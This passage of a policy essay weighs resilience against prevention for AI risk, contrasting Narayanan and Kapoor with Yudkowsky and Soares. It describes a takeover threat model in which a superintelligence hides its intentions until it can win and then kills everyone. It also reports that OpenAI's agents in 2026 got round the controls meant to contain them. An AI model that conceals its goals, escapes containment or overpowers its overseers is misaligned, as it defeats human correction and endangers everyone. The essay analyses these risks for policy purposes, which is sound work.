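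They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a handful of suppliers would be single points of failure. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that also appeared in their newsletter, adds that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. Toner makes a similar comparison, and the rapid appearance of GLM-5.3 supports both arguments.

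Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers using anything like today's methods can't control what a superintelligence would want, and that it would hide its intentions until it could win, then kill everyone, leaving nobody to restore services or learn from the mistake. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. If they are right, hospital backups and stockpiles would not protect against the largest danger, though they would still help with others.

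The two sides disagree on whether an AI system could become able to overpower humanity before people notice and correct its failures. Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence alone doesn't give a system that much power, and that ordinary methods such as monitoring and restricted access can keep people in control. Yudkowsky and Soares think practice on weak systems teaches too little about a system strong enough to resist correction, so people might have no chance to recover from the first serious failure.

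The events of 2026 don't settle this. OpenAI's agents got round controls meant to contain them, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but staff then shut them down and fixed the weaknesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The two sides disagree about what happens when an agent is able to stop the staff, and none of these agents came close to that.

The best way to divide a budget between resilience and prevention depends heavily on how much of the expected harm is irreversible. Suppose the expected loss from AI is 100, and a government can afford either a resilience programme that halves the recoverable part or a prevention programme that halves the irreversible part. If irreversible harm makes up 10 of the 100, resilience saves 45 and prevention saves 5. If it makes up 90, resilience saves 5 and prevention saves 45. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any such number because there is no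 record of similar events to calculate it from.

Toner limits her argument for adaptation to misuse by people. She is much less hopeful about adapting in time to the risk that AI systems themselves take over. She is more open to controls on the most advanced systems, because training them currently takes clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which governments can find. Prevention would then focus on the few projects that might produce an uncontrollable system, and resilience on abilities that will soon be widespread.

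Resilience can still offer some protection against loss of control. Bernardi and colleagues suggest requiring human approval for high-stakes decisions, protecting whistleblowers, and removing AI systems from important jobs when they do harm. These measures could stop a dangerous system early on, but only while people still have the power to carry them out.

The two approaches can also conflict. Restricting Mythos kept it from criminals but also from small clinics and volunteer programmers, and Z.ai argued for an open model on those grounds. If Toner is right about falling costs, controls on huge computing clusters can only delay a dangerous superintelligence, because the same ability would eventually need much less computing power. Governments would need to use that delay to find a reliable way to control such a system, since stockpiles and paper records could not substitute for that control.
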